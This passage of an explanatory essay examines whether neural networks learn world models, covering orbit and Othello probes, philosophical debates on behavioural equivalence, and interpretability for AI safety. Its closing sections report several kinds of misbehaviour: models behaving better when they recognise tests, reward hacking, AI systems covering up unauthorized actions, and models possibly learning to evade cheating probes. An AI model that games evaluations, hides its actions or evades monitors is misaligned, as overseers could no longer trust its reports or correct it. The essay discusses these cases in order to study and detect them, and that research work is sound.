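| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three don't depend on distance. The same search found the correct law in all five samples when it was given the oracle's predictions.

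The researchers conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for this, because a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions and the samples were random draws from the same test set. If one formula had described the network well, the search should have found it each time. The differences between the formulas therefore suggest that no simple formula fitted the predictions. The network still clearly failed to extrapolate by Newton's law.

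The oracle received the planets' masses directly, which explains part of its advantage but probably not the transformer's whole failure. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but an orbit reveals very little about that mass because heavy and light planets follow nearly the same path around a much heavier sun. The researchers reduced this problem by including the true force at two points of every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance still varied. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose motions around their common centre do reveal the masses. The formula for that transformer's predictions was F ∝ m₁/e^r, which is also wrong.

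Neural networks can avoid this failure. According to the paper, other researchers in 2023 recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers tested three general language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that these ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other times were poor, and the formulas fitted to those predictions were wrong. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

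### Positions on a line and Othello boards

The researchers also applied the probe to two worlds with finitely many states. One is Othello, and the other is a line of up to five positions on which an agent moves left, moves right or stays. After ordinary training, all five network designs they tested chose a legal next move at least 99% of the time.

On the line, scores were high with two positions and fell as the number of positions grew. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

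The Othello results are harder to interpret. The researchers compared transformers trained on Othello games with transformers that started from random weights. Besides running the probe, they trained both kinds of transformer to answer questions about the board.

| Test of the transformer | Random weights | Trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting the board | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Distinguishing boards | 0.84 | 0.62 |
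| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top half or the bottom? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs along the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Training on games did not improve the transformer's probe scores, yet it clearly helped with new questions about the board. The paper instead emphasises that, across the models, better probe scores went with greater accuracy on the three questions, with correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96.

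The mismatch may arise because the two kinds of test make different demands. A network that stores both the board and the order of the moves can easily learn to count discs. But when it learns random labels, it may rely partly on move order and so give different answers for the same board. A low score would then mean that the network doesn't extrapolate from the board alone, even if it represents the board. The probe's scores also depend on how much data it uses. With 10 examples per dataset, the transformer scored 0.86 for respecting the board and 0.36 for distinguishing boards; with 500, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. The Othello inputs were at most ten moves long, so the scores describe only openings.

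The researchers also examined what the networks had learned in place of the full state. The networks distinguished less between two states when the same moves were legal in both. For the Othello transformer, the score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. All five designs showed this pattern in both worlds. When the researchers trained networks to draw the board, the incorrect drawings often had exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

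These networks tend to group states as the first round of bisimilarity refinement does. If the output at each position is its set of legal moves, the first round splits a line of five positions into the left end, the right end and the three positions between them. The second round separates those three, since one is next to the left end, one is next to the right end and one is next to neither. A network has to tell all five apart to predict every later move, but its predictions on new tasks may still follow the coarser grouping.

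Earlier evidence that an Othello network represents the board and uses it to choose moves doesn't establish how the network will generalise after further training. Kumar and colleagues' experiment gives another reason for caution, because two networks drew skulls that looked identical, but changing the weights had very different effects in each network.

### Is sameness of behaviour enough?

Philosophers have debated for decades whether behaviour alone can show that a system thinks or understands. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that could pass as human in an hour-long typed conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and gives its next line. Block argued that the machine would have no more intelligence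 than a toaster, because all the intelligence came from the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

Block's machine is a conversational version of the history table. No one could build it, since its table would need more entries than there are particles in the observable universe. Block replied that he was challenging a behavioural definition of intelligence, and that a machine that cannot be built can still be a counterexample to a definition.

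Zenon Pylyshyn drew a related distinction in 1984. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also carry out the same algorithm using the same basic operations. The halves and odd-even programs are only weakly equivalent. Pylyshyn wanted theories of the mind to aim for strong equivalence. Since psychologists couldn't inspect the algorithm directly, he suggested indirect evidence such as response times. For the lamp, response times could distinguish updating the state token by token from combining tokens in a tree, which is much faster. Pylyshyn's proposal therefore adds timing to the interface.

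Both arguments assume there is a fact about which algorithm a system carries out, an assumption that Hilary Putnam and John Searle questioned. Suppose the lamp receives the inputs press, wait and press, so it is on, on and then off. Over the same period, a rock passes through three slightly different physical states, r₁, r₂ and r₃. If we let r₁ and r₂ stand for "on" and r₃ for "off", the rock has gone through the same sequence as the lamp. Putnam used this kind of mapping to argue that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton that takes no inputs. Searle suggested that the molecules in his wall must contain some pattern with the structure of the word processor WordStar.

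David Chalmers replied that an implementation must also get right what would have happened otherwise. The rock's mapping fails this test because it doesn't include what the rock would have done if the second token had been "press". Chalmers recognised that this condition was still too weak, because a system that only records its inputs could meet it. He therefore required the parts of the computation to correspond to parts of the object. Geiger and colleagues explain that he described computations as automata whose state is a list of components. On their account, the causal relations among the object's parts must match the rules that connect those components. With two lamps, for example, the object would need one part for each lamp, and pressing A would have to change only the part for A.

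This is a good answer to the rock example, but it leaves open how analysts may divide a system into parts. Sutter and colleagues proved that even mappings that respect causes become nearly trivial if they can be arbitrarily complicated. Geiger and colleagues add that the problem also affects claims about representation. What an internal state represents depends partly on its role in an algorithm, so rules that let a system implement too many algorithms also let it represent too many things.

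Functionalists have a strong answer to these arguments. They define a mental state by its causal role, which is what produces it, how it interacts with other states and what it leads to. A silicon chip and a brain could therefore share a state if it played the same role in both. Functionalists can deny that Block's machine is intelligent, because a list of conversations has no states that play the roles of beliefs and plans. They can also say that once two systems agree under every relevant intervention, there is no further fact about the mechanism.

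A defender of behavioural tests can add that Block's machine is too large to matter in practice. Any real system that converses well on a vast range of subjects has to compute most of its replies. We use similar reasoning when we credit other people with understanding without inspecting their brains. As with the goal-seeking agents discussed earlier, broad competence is good evidence that a system has some internal organisation, but not that it has a particular one. Claims about edits or further training depend on which organisation it has.

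On the pragmatic view, most uses of interpretability don't require a complete or unique explanation. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team explains why it stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and argues that researchers should choose safety-related tasks with measurable results. The team's main example is a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had uncovered a serious flaw in the test without a full account of the network.

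The team's own earlier work supports its case. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, often measuring progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations. It later learned more by testing whether classifiers built on the autoencoders' features worked better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't. Even complete information about a model would not guarantee an explanation. Millière and Buckner point out that one could write out a whole language model as a single mathematical function and still not understand why it gave a particular answer.

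One reader objected that scientists make their most important discoveries out of curiosity, often without being able to predict their use, and gave Newton as an example. Joshi and colleagues raise the more specific problem that a method can succeed on the task used to measure progress but fail elsewhere. For example, a probe can read a variable accurately even when pushing activations in the same direction doesn't reliably change behaviour. They see causal analysis as a complement to the pragmatic approach because researchers can use it to specify when a success should carry over to new conditions.

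### What near-term safety tools need

Anthropic has since made a similar change. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks' mechanisms. The team now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

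Lindsey gives several reasons. Developers often monitor models by reading their outputs and written reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. This makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and investigators need to find out why. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

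These uses depend on different claims in the table. A monitor needs a reading of the activations that reliably accompanies misbehaviour, but it doesn't need evidence that the model uses the variable. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model exploits flaws in the way its work is scored. If the probes work on the tasks where developers deploy them, they can serve as monitors. The title's claim that models "know" is stronger and would also need evidence about how the models use this signal.

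Other tools turn activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

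If activations can be accurately reconstructed from a description, the description carries information about them, but its ordinary meaning may still be false. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, because the training doesn't directly reward faithful explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods.

Investigators who want to explain why a model misbehaved need evidence that it used the representation their explanation cites. If a description suggests that an agent hid a mistake because it expected a penalty, they could return the agent to the same point, change the activations that seem to represent the penalty, and see whether it still hides the mistake. They would also need to compare the result with the effects of other changes of the same size, since any large disturbance might alter the agent's behaviour.

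The 8% figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from a version of the model edited by subtracting a vector to suppress its recognition of tests. Treating 8% as the unedited model's rate in ordinary use requires assuming that the edit removed this recognition and changed nothing else that matters. The result still showed that the original 0% was not a safe estimate.

Relying on a monitor can also require a claim about how further training will change the model. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat in ways the probe doesn't detect. The probe's accuracy before this training can't show which will happen. Developers could test this by training copies of the model against the probe, then using another method to check them for cheating.
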